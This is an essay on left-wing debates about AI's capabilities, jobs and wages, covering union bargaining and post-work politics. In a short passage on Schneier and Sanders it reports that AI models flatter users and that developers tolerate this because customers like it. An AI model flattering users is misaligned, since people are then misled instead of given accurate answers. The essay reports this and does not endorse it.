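Piper goes too far when she credits almost all of a chatbot's intelligent behaviour to these later stages. GPT-2 was a small model, and Millière and Buckner note that its larger successor, GPT-3, could already pick up a new task, such as translation, from a few examples in the request. A reader of Piper's article correctly pointed out that every chatbot still outputs the next token after these stages. Next-token prediction accurately describes the first stage of training and how a chatbot produces text, but it is a poor basis for saying what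 the system cannot do.

People can reject the autocomplete argument without believing that machines have minds. Lin thinks that current models lack human-like understanding and settled beliefs, and that treating them as people is another misconception. Describing how the models work can also help people predict errors. In his Pluralistic lecture *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, Doctorow explained that a coding model may call a nonexistent software library because the name fits the usual pattern, and that hackers can then publish a malicious library under that name. This is a good reason to check the code, but finding out how often the rest of it works requires testing.

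### Distrust of the companies

If AI were only autocomplete, the large investment in it would need explaining, and Kagan-Kans says that many on the left explain it as a swindle. He cites *The AI Con* (2025), by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, and Doctorow's argument that technology companies inflate one bubble after another to keep their share prices up.

He concedes that the suspicion has a history. Matt Bruenig, a left-wing policy writer who does not accept the autocomplete view, told him that the industry had spent the previous decade promoting cryptocurrencies that seemed useless for producing anything. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, said that when executives warn that their product may destroy the world but continue to build it, listeners conclude that the executives are psychopaths or do not believe what they say.

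Kagan-Kans replies that a dishonest seller may still have a working product. He points to ChatGPT's very fast adoption, mostly by ordinary people, and to AI companies whose revenue was growing five- to tenfold a year. Paying customers are better evidence than an executive's speech, because many renew after trying the product. This shows that people find AI useful for something, but it is far from showing that AI can replace an employee.

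Several writers on the left now distrust the AI industry without concluding that its technology doesn't work. Salvaggio (2026), in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, expected the industry to exaggerate more as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares, but he also expected real advances. He denied that better models vindicate the industry's wider project. Villarreal (2026), in *Marxism in the Age of AI*, accepts that there is a bubble but argues that scepticism about AI's capabilities has distorted left-wing analysis. He also argues that current methods are on course to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities.

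The word "AI" may help distrust spread from the companies to everything they make. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, argue that the word doesn't refer to any single thing, and that people who protest against AI as though it were one agent end up reinforcing the companies' hype. Because the word covers so many different systems, someone who has rightly concluded that one product is a gimmick can also dismiss a coding system they have never used.

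### Useless and job-destroying

Kagan-Kans finds the left's position on jobs close to incoherent, because the left claims both that bosses are about to replace workers with AI and that AI cannot do the work. Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist at *The New York Times*, makes the same charge in *The left need sharper AI politics* (2026), mocking warnings that "essentially useless technologies" will nevertheless let plutocrats oppress the world.

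AI can do a job badly and still replace the people who did it. Suppose a company employs 20 people to answer customers' questions, at £30,000 each, or £600,000 a year in total. The manager keeps eight of them for £240,000 and pays £60,000 for a chatbot, which saves £300,000 a year. The chatbot gives worse answers, so the company loses customers who brought in £200,000 of profit a year. It is still £100,000 a year better off, and 12 people have lost their jobs. If those customers had brought in £400,000, the company would have been £100,000 a year worse off, but the 12 would still have been out of work at least until somebody noticed the mistake.

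Doctorow reconciles the claims in the second way, by saying that a salesman can persuade a boss to buy an AI that cannot do the job. The podcast host Hayes, in *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, starts from the same idea, that a technology may not need to work particularly well to remake the world.

A manager who mistakenly replaces staff with bad AI can lose customers to a rival that keeps its staff, so such errors tend to shrink over time, at least where customers have a choice. A useless machine could therefore cause a wave of dismissals but would be unlikely to cause lasting mass unemployment. The charge of contradiction applies to someone who predicts that worthless software will permanently displace workers, but the writers Kagan-Kans quotes do not predict that. Doctorow expects the bad AI to disappear after the firings, leaving nobody to do the work. Bender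 and Hanna say that AI will not replace most people's jobs but will make them worse.

The fall in demand on Upwork for freelance work exposed to AI could support either side. Clients may have accepted worse work because it was cheap, which would fit Doctorow's view, or they may have found that a chatbot handled short jobs perfectly well, which would fit Kagan-Kans's.

### The quotations and the climate comparison

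Kagan-Kans's four magazines and few well-known critics are a small sample of a political movement, and he chose them to make a point. He left out *Jacobin*, probably the best-known socialist magazine in the United States, which had already run a cover story on AI and the risk of human extinction. In *my cover story in jacobin on ai capitalism and the x risk*, the story's author made much the same complaint as Kagan-Kans, that the left has not engaged seriously with AI.

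Kagan-Kans gives at least one quotation too much weight, treating Doctorow's remark that AI is "just a word guessing program" as central to the lecture. Doctorow made the remark in passing, to explain why coding errors are hard to spot. He mainly argued that companies fund AI tools to turn workers into assistants to machines, and he allowed that the tools sometimes find tumours that radiologists miss. But he also said that he did not consider AI an especially important technology and that it "can't do your job", so Kagan-Kans did not misjudge his general opinion.

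The magazine quotations are mostly about whether machines know, think or understand, and a writer can deny that they do without denying that they perform well. *In defense of stochastic parrots*, for example, defends the parrot description while arguing that language models are useful, "and that's the problem". But the *N+1* article also forecast in autumn 2025 that AI's improvement, which it described as already slowing, would stall. That was a claim about capability, and the rise in Remote Labor Index scores over the following year proved it wrong.

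Kagan-Kans compares the autocomplete argument with an old climate-denial argument, that carbon dioxide can't matter much because it makes up only about 0.04% of the atmosphere. It does matter, because it absorbs infrared radiation in a way that nitrogen and oxygen do not. In both cases people take a modest-sounding description of a mechanism as proof that its effects must be small. This is a fair criticism of that one inference.

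The comparison with climate denial is less fair when applied to the people involved. Climate deniers rejected the findings of a broad and largely independent body of scientists, and fossil fuel companies paid to spread the doubt. With AI, the companies that stand to profit make many of the boldest claims, and academics disagree among themselves. Kagan-Kans himself thinks that industry researchers have probably become too optimistic as university researchers became too sceptical. Outsiders therefore have more reason to doubt an AI executive's claims than to doubt temperature records, although this is a weaker excuse where public tests exist.

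Piper borrows a more fitting climate comparison from the philosopher Joseph Heath, who coined "highbrow misinformation" for misleading claims about climate change that circulate among well-read people in respected publications. These claims are phrased so that they are rarely false, but they leave most readers with the wrong idea. The claim that AI "only predicts the next word" misleads in the same way, and a writer can repeat it in good faith.

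### Capability denial

People who fear a catastrophe from AI use a broader term, *capability denial*, for insisting that AI cannot do things that tests show it can. The people they describe this way reject the label. In online forums, those who use the term argue that people who dislike something tend to believe it is bad in every way, including at its job. This would be a case of motivated reasoning, or judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. Companies could lead people to underrate AI further. If customers resent talking to machines, firms will hide their best AI or use it only behind the scenes, and the public will mostly encounter the cheapest chatbots.

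Participants in these discussions also see denial among *accelerationists*, who want AI developed as fast as possible. Some accelerationists are confident that AI will only ever be a tool for fulfilling human wishes, and dismiss the idea that it could outgrow human control. They have no quarrel with employers and often have money in the industry. If they also underrate AI, labour politics cannot be the only cause, and a more general tendency to believe what is convenient would explain both groups' views.

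However, the label "denial" covers both claims that can be tested now and claims that cannot. Saying that AI cannot write working code contradicts test results. Doubting that AI will escape human control means making a forecast that no present test can settle, and calling that doubt denial assumes it is mistaken. The evidence for how common either belief is comes mostly from comment threads and conversations.

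Piper offers an explanation that depends less on ideology. In her experience, people take AI seriously if their daily work has led them to use it on something hard. She finds that most socialists are convinced AI is hype, except those with data-analysis jobs, and that journalists and sociologists are mostly scornful while programmers and economists are impressed. This is one journalist's impression. If it is right, the left's intellectuals may underrate AI partly because so many of them write for a living, and Piper thinks AI still writes less well than the best people do.

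### What underrating AI costs the left

Kagan-Kans thinks the main harm is passivity, because critics who see AI as a bubble wait for it to burst and neglect decisions about regulation, the design of a universal basic income, and the use of AI to improve public services. He also cites a survey in which 44% of Republican political consultants used AI daily for work, compared with 28% of Democratic ones. The Gallup panel of ordinary workers showed no comparable gap between the parties.

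The left's record on policy is better than he suggests. Brian Merchant, a journalist and labour critic of AI, replied in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* that public opinion was already on the left's side. Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) reported in August that Democrats had no agreed plan for AI, but that the proposals they did have usually came from the party's left. Opinion in the magazines has also shifted, more readily than climate denial has. In September 2026 *The Nation*, one of the four magazines that Kagan-Kans quoted, published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), which called for fear and aggressive regulation. Three days later, Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) criticised the left-wing habit of dismissing warnings about AI as "criti-hype", exaggeration that helps the companies it is meant to attack.

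Catherine Bracy of TechEquity, a progressive advocacy group in California, writes in *The Critics are Right* that anyone working on AI policy on the left has to admit that dismissal of AI is widespread. But she thinks it "doesn't really matter", politically, whether the dismissers are correct, because AI is already changing society. TechEquity leads a coalition of more than 40 groups, including labour and civil rights organisations, which has campaigned for AI safeguards in California on the assumption that the effects will be profound. Bracy thinks dismissal makes it harder for the left to persuade people. In her account, conservatives speak about AI in terms of children, faith and human dignity, while progressives who take it seriously talk about governance and corporate power, and those who call it fake have no story to tell.

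Bracy is right about much legislation. If a program wrongly marks an employee for dismissal, the employee needs a right of appeal however capable the program is. Other policies do depend on how capable AI is. If AI does poor work, unions can defend jobs by demanding quality standards and making employers liable for errors, and customers have reason to support them. If it does good work cheaply, the same standards will protect few workers, and the argument will shift to who receives the income.

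Douthat wants the left to face that second case. The left could try to preserve human jobs even where machines are cheaper, for the sake of dignity and bargaining power, or it could tax the new wealth and pay everyone a dividend. He expects public-sector unions to favour preserving jobs. He thinks this could turn into simple protection of their members, though he sees a nobler version in keeping people in charge of important decisions. The dividend would fulfil an old Marxist hope of freedom from work, and some technology executives already seem eager to offer it, perhaps on terms that leave them in control.

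## The view that AI should be judged first by what it does to workers

Many labour critics would ask who decides how an employer uses a machine before asking how much AI can do, because the same machine can shorten the working day or shrink the payroll. Among the best known of these critics is Brian Merchant, who wrote *Blood in the Machine* (2023), a sympathetic history of the Luddites of 1811. "It's not really a question of how powerful the technology is," he says in *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He thinks that throughout two centuries of automation, the question has been what managers can do with a machine, such as justify layoffs or flood a market with cheaper, worse goods.

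In Solidarity's *AI demands a class struggle response*, a member of a socialist reading group wants socialists to stop judging AI on "its own supposed merits" and to treat it as a way for employers to discipline workers.

If this is right, a claim about what AI can do is also part of a dispute over pay and staffing. When an executive announces that AI will soon do the work of junior accountants, investors expect higher profits and the accountants become reluctant to ask for a raise. Merchant told Charter, a publication about the workplace, that such forecasts differ widely from what happens in practice. Even if the forecast is wrong, the announcement may hold down the accountants' pay.

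### How a threat can lower pay

In simple bargaining theory, a tool could cut wages without anybody using it. Suppose an employee does work worth £60,000 a year to her employer and could earn £20,000 elsewhere. If the employer has no substitute for her, the two gain £40,000 by continuing together. If they split that gain equally, she earns £40,000 and the employer keeps £20,000.

Now the employer can buy an AI system that would do her job poorly but still be worth £20,000 a year after its costs. Keeping her yields only £20,000 more than she and the employer could get separately, and splitting that equally cuts her pay to £30,000. The employer never uses the AI, which would do only a third as much useful work as she does, but she has still lost a quarter of her pay.

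| Yearly value of the AI's work, after costs | Her pay | Cost to the employer of promising not to replace her |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | £40,000 | £0 |
| £20,000 | £30,000 | £10,000 |
| £36,000 | £22,000 | £18,000 |
| £45,000 | None, because the employer replaces her | £25,000 |

During the negotiation, beliefs about the AI matter as much as its real value. If the worker wrongly thinks that a worthless program could do £20,000 of her work, she may needlessly accept £30,000. If she and the employer both know that the program is worthless, the threat won't work. So critics who tell workers that AI is useless are also influencing the negotiation, which is dangerous for workers if the employer can carry out the threat.

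Merchant has collected accounts from hundreds of workers, though he admits that the sample is partly self-selected. Illustrators and copywriters told him they had lost the most work on material the public never sees, such as pictures for internal presentations, where clients will settle for something 60% or 70% as good. Many translators now correct AI output, and managers can pay them less on the grounds that correcting takes less skill. Willison (2025), a software developer who summarised Merchant's interviews with 12 copywriters, quotes one who went from feeling valued to editing AI text.

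These people lost work or had their rates cut, so their stories do not isolate the effect of a threat. There is also no record of raises that workers were too afraid to request. Managers can also use AI as an excuse. Merchant cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has said that many companies engage in "AI washing", blaming AI for layoffs they wanted anyway.

### Merchant's reply to Kagan-Kans

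Merchant published *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* in his newsletter, also called Blood in the Machine, soon after Kagan-Kans's essay appeared in February 2026. As evidence, he cites polls in which more Americans are worried about AI than enthusiastic, majority support for AI laws in New York, Colorado and California, and local campaigns against data centres. He also suspects that critics accuse the left of ignorance because they want to change the subject from labour, energy use and the copying of artists' work.

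The Hollywood strikes of 2023 are Merchant's best example. The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, was on strike from May to September, and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, from July to November. Both unions made streaming pay a central issue and also demanded limits on AI. Merchant says the public widely cheered the strikes, and a Gallup poll that August supports this, with 72% of Americans siding with the writers and 19% with the studios. But people who sided with the writers may have cared about streaming pay, or disliked studio executives, without having a view on AI.

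Support for regulation is also broad. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters* (2026) reports that more than 70% of likely voters in a May 2025 survey favoured state and federal regulation of AI. The Nation (2025) cites a Pew poll in which 58% of Americans worried that regulation would not go far enough and 21% that it would go too far. Neither poll shows that labour arguments persuaded anyone, since a parent worried about chatbots and a worker worried about layoffs could give the same answer. Merchant concedes that the left cannot take full credit, because AI executives have advertised their plans to automate everyone's work. Bracy attributes much of the progress in public opinion to the industry's bad behaviour and the "almost comically villainous" way its billionaires talk.

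Merchant and Kagan-Kans are partly arguing about different things. Kagan-Kans accused left-wing intellectuals of misunderstanding AI, but a movement can misunderstand a technology and still win elections over it. Merchant has a strong answer to the charge that the left has been passive, since Hollywood unions had won AI clauses more than two years before Kagan-Kans wrote.

### Jobs that AI makes worse

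The cover of Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* gives "LOL" as the answer to whether AI will replace all our jobs. Their slogan, that AI will not take your job but will make it a lot worse, is more careful. They explain it using the writers' strike in *Beyond the Hype*, their summary of the book.

Film companies pay much less for rewriting a script than for writing an original one. John Lopez, of the guild's working group on AI, warned that a producer could have a chatbot write a draft and then pay a writer the lower rate to fix it. If an original script earned £100,000 and a rewrite £30,000 (figures invented for illustration), the producer could save £70,000 even if the draft were so bad that the writer had to replace every line, because the job would still count as a rewrite.

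Bender and Hanna also say that image and text generators have drastically reduced openings for graphic designers, video game artists and journalists, even though the tools do not do the work adequately. This is displacement in the ordinary sense, so their slogan is true only if "taking your job" means doing it as well as you do. That distinction may matter little to a designer without clients. They add that some products sold as AI depend on poorly paid people in other countries who moderate content, test chatbots or steer supposedly driverless vehicles. In a passage quoted by the design magazine Eye, they say that an executive who threatens to replace staff with AI is threatening to replace them with stolen data and overworked labour.

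Cory Doctorow calls a worker in this position a *reverse centaur*. In discussions of automation, a centaur is a person assisted by a machine, like a human head on a horse's strong body. A reverse centaur is a person who serves the machine. In a lecture, he describes a hospital that could use AI to give each scan a second look, which would cost more and catch more tumours. He thinks AI companies would rather help the hospital fire nine out of ten radiologists, leaving one to approve the machine's diagnoses and take the blame for its mistakes. If the ten had each read 50 scans in an eight-hour day, the remaining one would have to check 500, at less than a minute each.

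In a summary reproduced by Willison, Doctorow says AI companies promise investors that bosses will fire workers, keep half their salaries and give the other half to the AI company. On this account, the size of the market for AI depends on the size of the wage bill, so a tool that only made employees happier would not justify the investment. Doctorow's account fits products designed to replace staff better than it fits the subscriptions that many people buy for themselves.

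Hagen Blix, who wrote *Why We Fear AI* (2025) with Ingeborg Glimmer, regards AI mainly as a way to depress wages, by letting employers divide up skilled office work and give it to lower-paid workers. Suppose a translator earning £40,000 a year handles 100 long documents, and an editor earning £24,000 can handle the same number with £4,000 of AI software. Output per worker has not changed, but the £16,000 cut in wages is split between the employer, who saves £12,000, and the software company, which collects £4,000. An economist could reply that society gains if it no longer has to spend years training translators. But the employer and the software company receive the whole gain unless customers pay less or editors can bargain for a share.

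Blix also wants to explain why AI seems inevitable. In Mak's podcast interview *Why We Fear AI w/ Hagen Blix*, the two connect that impression with neoliberalism, the politics of leaving economic decisions to markets. Workers have little reason to negotiate if they believe that AI will arrive on its makers' terms whatever they do.

### Technical problems and economic ones

Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, accept that AI is already useful for many tasks. In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, they give the example of a doctor with an AI assistant. The doctor could use the time saved to listen to patients, or the practice's managers could give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. Schneier and Sanders say market incentives, not the technology, will determine which happens.

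Schneier and Sanders count factual errors, missing context and vulnerability to tricks as technical problems, and say that developers have made progress on them. The economic problems are how to divide the gains and the energy bill, and how to pay the publishers whose work trained the models. Some faults are both technical and economic. Flattering users is a technical fault, but Schneier and Sanders say developers tolerate it because customers like it.

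They propose addressing the economic problems by raising taxes on profits and redistributing the proceeds, strengthening antitrust enforcement, and legally requiring companies to serve people other than their main shareholders. They also want AI companies to pay for their energy use and environmental damage. They oppose relying on pauses in research or bans on new data centres because they think these leave the economic system unchanged. They cite Apertus, a Swiss model that public institutions trained on licensed data using public computers and hydropower, as evidence that AI can develop under other incentives.

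In the doctor example, the outcome depends on the assistant's capability as well as managers' incentives. If the assistant makes frequent mistakes, a practice that quintuples each doctor's patient list will harm patients and face lawsuits. If it is excellent, managers will be much more tempted to fire four doctors. A reader of the essay objected separately that an AI able to break into computers is dangerous whoever owns it. Schneier and Sanders's division works best for questions about pay and staffing, where the harm depends on who gives the orders.

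### What unions have asked for

The contract that ended the writers' strike bars studios from treating AI text as source material in a way that reduces a writer's pay or credit. Studios must also tell writers when material they are given came from AI, and may not force them to use AI. Actors won rules on consent and payment when studios make digital copies of them. Neither union won a complete ban on AI.

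Other unions have bargained for advance notice or compensation. The Culinary Workers Union in Las Vegas negotiated severance pay in 2023 for members who lose their jobs to new technology. American dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts went further and won a contract in 2025 that bars fully automated port equipment.

Merchant's preferred example is the PEN Guild, which represents journalists at the American political news company Politico. Its contract requires managers to give notice and negotiate before they introduce AI that would significantly change its members' work. In late 2025, an arbitrator ruled that managers had broken the agreement. Merchant accepts that this process is slow and far from ideal, but he values having any mechanism at all. He told Hayes that workers without a union have had little to rely on except publicly shaming companies that use AI, and that shaming mostly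 works in creative industries.

For employees outside unions, the labour movement has turned to legislation. In 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have restricted the use of automated systems to discipline and fire people. The California Federation of Labor Unions and its president, Lorena Gonzalez, proposed a larger set of bills in 2026. According to *The real AI jobs apocalypse* (Merchant, 2026), they wanted protection from surveillance as well as exploitation. By October, Merchant (2026) was describing Gonzalez on his podcast, *Blood in the Machine*, as a driving force behind the state's new laws on AI at work.

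### Divisions among unions

Construction unions have different interests because their members, including electricians, pipefitters and labourers, build data centres. North America's Building Trades Unions, the federation that represents them, has supported the projects. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* reports that local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. Merchant counts such victories as successes for the labour side, but they postpone or cancel jobs for electricians waiting for work.

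Merchant wants union organisers to work with the campaigners against data centres. At a city hall meeting in Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, he saw film and television workers alongside nurses, students and homeowners, and the campaign there stopped a planned data centre. But the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, includes both actors and electricians, and under a policy of stopping data centres, electricians would give up wages now to protect actors from losses later. Most construction work ends when the building opens, so electricians have good reason to take it while they can. Leigh Phillips, writing in Jacobin, warned the left against treating blue-collar workers as "class traitors" for wanting these jobs.

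White-collar unions do not all agree either. In 2025 the American Federation of Teachers accepted $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to set up an academy that trains teachers to use AI, while some members of other unions refuse to use it at all. Merchant complains that many union leaders are too timid about AI because they fear looking like Luddites. He thinks opposition to AI could unite workers, which is plausible in animation but much less so in construction.

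### If the models are highly capable

Parts of the labour view depend on AI being unreliable. Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), argues that exaggerated claims have encouraged hospitals and armies to use systems that are not ready. This is a serious objection to unreliable systems, but it weakens as models improve. The degraded job of correcting AI output also depends on there being many errors to correct. If errors become rare, a translator who now checks every sentence for half her old pay may lose that work too.

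Gita Jackson's Aftermath reply to Kagan-Kans, *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*, makes both kinds of argument. Jackson asks who benefits from AI, which remains a good question however capable AI becomes. But Jackson also says that models cannot reason, citing as proof that they often miscount the letter R in "strawberry". Models process text as tokens, which usually contain several letters, so a model can fail at spelling and still write a report that a client would pay for.

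The claim that owners decide who gains holds at any level of AI capability, and it matters more as the gains grow. But the remedy weakens as AI improves. The writers could win in 2023 because the studios could not make new scripts without them. If a chatbot could have written acceptable ones, the strike would have cost the studios much less. In the bargaining example, a promise not to replace the employee costs the employer £10,000 a year when the AI's work is worth £20,000, and £25,000 when it is worth £45,000. An employer who has made that promise also has to compete with rivals who have not, so unions would need industry-wide contracts or help from the law.

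The argument from customers' interests also gets stronger as AI improves. Jon Bateman, who interviewed Merchant for Carnegie, asked how to weigh a translator's living against the benefit of instant translation for everyone else. Merchant welcomed translation apps for tourists, since few tourists ever hired an interpreter, but said he had no answer for cases where the machine competes with people already doing the work. Bateman said he loves a grocery cooperative near his home that pays its staff decently, but he increasingly shops at cheaper chains.

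Merchant has responded to the rapid progress of 2026 by arguing that it does not look like progress from inside a workplace. In September he wrote that the predicted jobs apocalypse had arrived only "kind of", and that AI was mostly making workers miserable. In November he said that its effect on productivity had been mixed, that companies were cutting their AI spending and rehiring people they had laid off, and that life had not improved for most people other than software engineers, startup founders and producers of online content. In July he had granted that AI can write decent code, though people still have to check it, and said he did not know whether it would be central or peripheral to an office in ten years.

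Low unemployment fits this account, but evidence about workplaces reflects older models. A company that rehired staff in the autumn was probably reacting to tools it had bought months earlier. The best score on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled between mid-2026 and November, so a manager who was right to give up on an agent in the summer might decide differently about its successor. Software engineers, whom Merchant treats as an exception, work in one of the occupations where companies have used AI most heavily, so their experience may be an early sign of what will happen to other office workers.

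Hanna still sees AI as a weapon for employers. In October she told Hayes (2026), in *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back*, that AI is "leveraged as a cudgel against the working class". Hayes added that employers use it far more often to monitor, control and devalue workers than to eliminate their jobs.

Other writers on the left have adopted the labour view without assuming that AI models are weak. Garrison Lovely, who wrote Jacobin's cover story on AI and human extinction, argues in Jacobin's *The Bosses' Oldest Dream* (2026) that the designers of the first computers had labour discipline in mind and that the AI industry is completing their project. He treats the replacement of workers as real, citing the disputed Stanford research on falling employment among young workers in exposed occupations. Phillips calls for a "pincer movement" of labour power and state regulation. If AI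 becomes good enough to break strikes, that strategy would have to rely mainly on regulation, and workers would depend more on their votes than on their ability to stop production.

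## The anti-work and post-work view of automation

Unions usually fight to keep or improve jobs. Anti-work writers ask why people should need jobs at all, and post-work writers hope that machines will remove the need. Most of them belong to the radical left and dislike employment at least as much as the labour critics do, yet they disagree about machines. People who hate their jobs now have the same disagreement about AI.

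### Why machines did not bring leisure

Paul Lafargue's pamphlet *The Right To Be Lazy*, which he revised in a Paris prison in 1883, attacked the French workers who had demanded a "right to work" in the revolution of 1848. He compared a woman knitting by hand, who made five stitches a minute, with a circular knitting machine that made 30,000. One minute of the machine's output matched 100 hours of hers, so he reckoned that each minute it ran could have given her ten days of rest. Instead, factory workers were spending 12 to 14 hours a day at their machines.

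Lafargue, Karl Marx's son-in-law, partly blamed the workers' own love of work. When unsold goods piled up and factories closed, they begged for more hours. He wanted them to share out the work like water on a ship in distress. People who worked 12 hours a day for half the year and had no work for the other half could work six hours a day all year round. He ultimately wanted to limit the working day to three hours. The pamphlet is partly satire, and it leaves out the workers' real reason for begging, which was that they had no other income. Later writers proposed a basic income to address this problem.

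He also thought that shorter hours would speed up automation, because employers buy machines when labour becomes scarce and expensive. His example was Manchester, where mill owners adopted an automatic spinning machine after spinners refused to work such long days. In the AI debate, people usually expect automation to come first and hope that shorter hours will follow.

Some of the labour that machines saved went into serving the rich. Lafargue cited the 1861 census of England and Wales, which counted 1,208,648 domestic servants, slightly more than textile factory workers and miners combined.

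The anthropologist David Graeber (2013) gave a similar explanation for the twentieth century in *On the phenomenon of bullshit jobs*. Keynes predicted in 1930 that technology would cut the working week to 15 hours by the century's end. Machines did take over much farm and factory work, but the share of Americans in professional, managerial, clerical, sales and service jobs rose from a quarter to three-quarters. Graeber argued that many people in fields such as telemarketing and corporate law secretly consider their jobs pointless. He rejected the usual explanation, that people chose more goods over more free time, because few of the new jobs involve making goods. He believed that pointless jobs persist because people treat work as a virtue and because a population with free time frightens its rulers.

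Graeber's evidence in the essay is thin. He relied heavily on conversations, including one with an old school friend, a musician turned corporate lawyer, who said his own job should not exist. Graeber accepted that nobody can measure social value objectively, so he let workers judge their own jobs. He also admitted that his claim is puzzling, since a profit-seeking company should not pay for useless work.

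A reader on Libcom, a website that republished the essay, suggested an answer. When Britain's National Health Service introduced an internal market, it needed procurement staff and accountants on both sides of each transaction. Their work was necessary for running the market, but not for treating patients. If this is right, AI might not get rid of such work, because making contracts and invoices cheaper to produce could encourage managers to demand more of them.

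### Refusing work without relying on machines

Bob Black's 1985 essay *The Abolition of Work* begins "No one should ever work". It defines work as forced labour, meaning production that people carry out under economic or political pressure, so a person who digs a garden for pleasure is not working. Black wanted to abolish most production outright. He cited a guess by the writers Paul and Percival Goodman that 5% of the work then being done would meet basic needs for food, clothing and shelter. He hoped to turn the remaining tasks into play by letting people do them in short spells, in company they liked and without a boss.

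He discussed automation last and gave it only "a modest place". He did not want robots to do everything, because he wanted to do things himself. He also doubted that machines save work. He cited the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins, who estimated that hunter-gatherers worked about four hours a day, and argued that work increased with agriculture and again with industry. He wrote that computer enthusiasts "work like dogs" and would probably make everyone else do the same.

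*The Problem with Work* (2011), by the Duke University political theorist Kathi Weeks, also makes an anti-work argument that does not depend on better machines. Weeks argues that even Marxists and feminists have treated paid work as natural, and so have fought over its terms without questioning its place in life. She supports a basic income and shorter hours.

In a 2021 interview with Álvaro Briales, *La pregunta no es cómo producir igual o más riqueza social*, she said she distrusted both people who praise technology for freeing workers and people who blame it for job losses. In her view, both treat technology as though it were in charge, when governments and owners of capital make the decisions. She did not want the case for a basic income to depend on whether new jobs will absorb displaced workers. She would defend it because wages are unequal by race and sex, because women do a great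 deal of unpaid care, and because jobs injure people.

So she could argue for a basic income whether AI turns out to be powerful or useless. The size of the payment depends more on the technology, since a country in which machines do much of the work could afford to pay people more for not working.

### Full automation as a political demand

Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams made automation central to their programme in *Inventing the Future* (2015). They predicted that over the next two decades the world economy would become less and less able to provide enough jobs, partly because software would take over clerical work, call centres and data entry. Just over halfway through that period, American unemployment is 4.0%, so the shortage has not appeared there.

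They demanded full automation, a shorter working week, a universal basic income and an end to the work ethic. They wanted unions to stop resisting automation and to press for job-sharing and shorter weeks. Like Lafargue, they proposed raising the cost of labour to encourage employers to automate. According to *Demanding a Post-Work World* (Danaher, 2015), they insisted that a basic income should be enough to live on, go to everybody and be paid on top of other welfare. A smaller payment that replaced public services could leave poor people worse off.

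Aaron Bastani, co-founder of the British left-wing outlet Novara Media, gave the idea its best-known slogan, "fully automated luxury communism", also the title of his 2019 manifesto. Truthdig's *So-Called Luxury Communists Envision a Post-Work Society Ahead* quotes him demanding "the full automation of everything and common ownership of that which is automated". He wanted a working week of 10 or 12 hours, a guaranteed income and guaranteed housing. *Climate, communism and the Age of Affluence?*, a review of the book by Dale (2019), describes climate breakdown as Bastani's main concern. Briales raised a practical worry about resources, since Bastani proposes asteroid mining to solve shortages of minerals such as lithium.

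John Danaher, a philosopher, defends two separate claims in *Automation and Utopia*, that widespread technological unemployment is possible and that work is bad. He sets out the second in The Philosophers' Magazine's *The Case Against Work*, where he considers three versions of it:

- Some forms of work are bad. Danaher finds this too weak, because a critic can reply that employers should reform those jobs or that people should find better ones.
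- Work is bad by its very nature. He finds this too strong, because societies could conceivably organise work differently.
- Work is *structurally* bad. Labour markets in most rich countries have settled into a pattern that makes work very bad for many people, and the pattern is getting worse. This is the version he accepts.

The structural version explains why individuals cannot easily escape. If one employee stops answering messages at night, the promotion may go to a colleague who still does. This version also lets Danaher accept that some people enjoy their jobs, and he declines to call them deluded in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*.

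Danaher sympathises with Srnicek and Williams but thinks that two of their aims, full automation and stronger labour, conflict. If London's trains drove themselves, a strike by train drivers would not disrupt the city. A basic income would help strikers hold out longer, but this is little use against an employer who can manage without them. Workers would therefore have to win the income, or part-ownership of the machines, while employers still need them.

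A second objection comes from socialists who want to share work out. *Post-Work Socialism* (2022), an essay in the journal Catalyst, contrasts the older socialist ideal, in which everybody does a share of the necessary work, with the newer one, in which a basic income frees people from having to work. Suppose a community of 100 adults needs 2,000 hours of work a week. If everybody shares it, each person works 20 hours. If 40 people live on a basic income instead, the other 60 must work more than 33 hours each. Supporters of a basic income could reply that higher wages would attract volunteers. The dispute would matter less if machines reduced the necessary work to 100 hours a week, because everybody could do one hour and few people would resent those who did none.

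### Who expects to share the gains

People who dislike their jobs will welcome a machine that replaces them if they expect enough income afterwards. Suppose an office worker earns £30,000 a year and would give up £10,000 of it to leave her job. She would be glad to lose the job if she were sure of an income above £20,000. If she expects either a public dividend of £25,000 or benefits of £5,000, she is better off on average only if the chance of the dividend is above 75%. A colleague who hates the job more, and would give up £15,000 to leave it, needs a chance above 50%. People who strongly dislike work will accept a lower chance of the dividend, but few who think it unlikely will welcome AI.

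Whether automation comes with public control or ownership accounts for most of the split between the writers who welcome it and the labour critics who fight it. Srnicek, Williams and Bastani ask for automation on those terms, while labour critics see it being introduced without either. Black is an exception, because he would not want a "pushbutton paradise" even if he owned a share of it.

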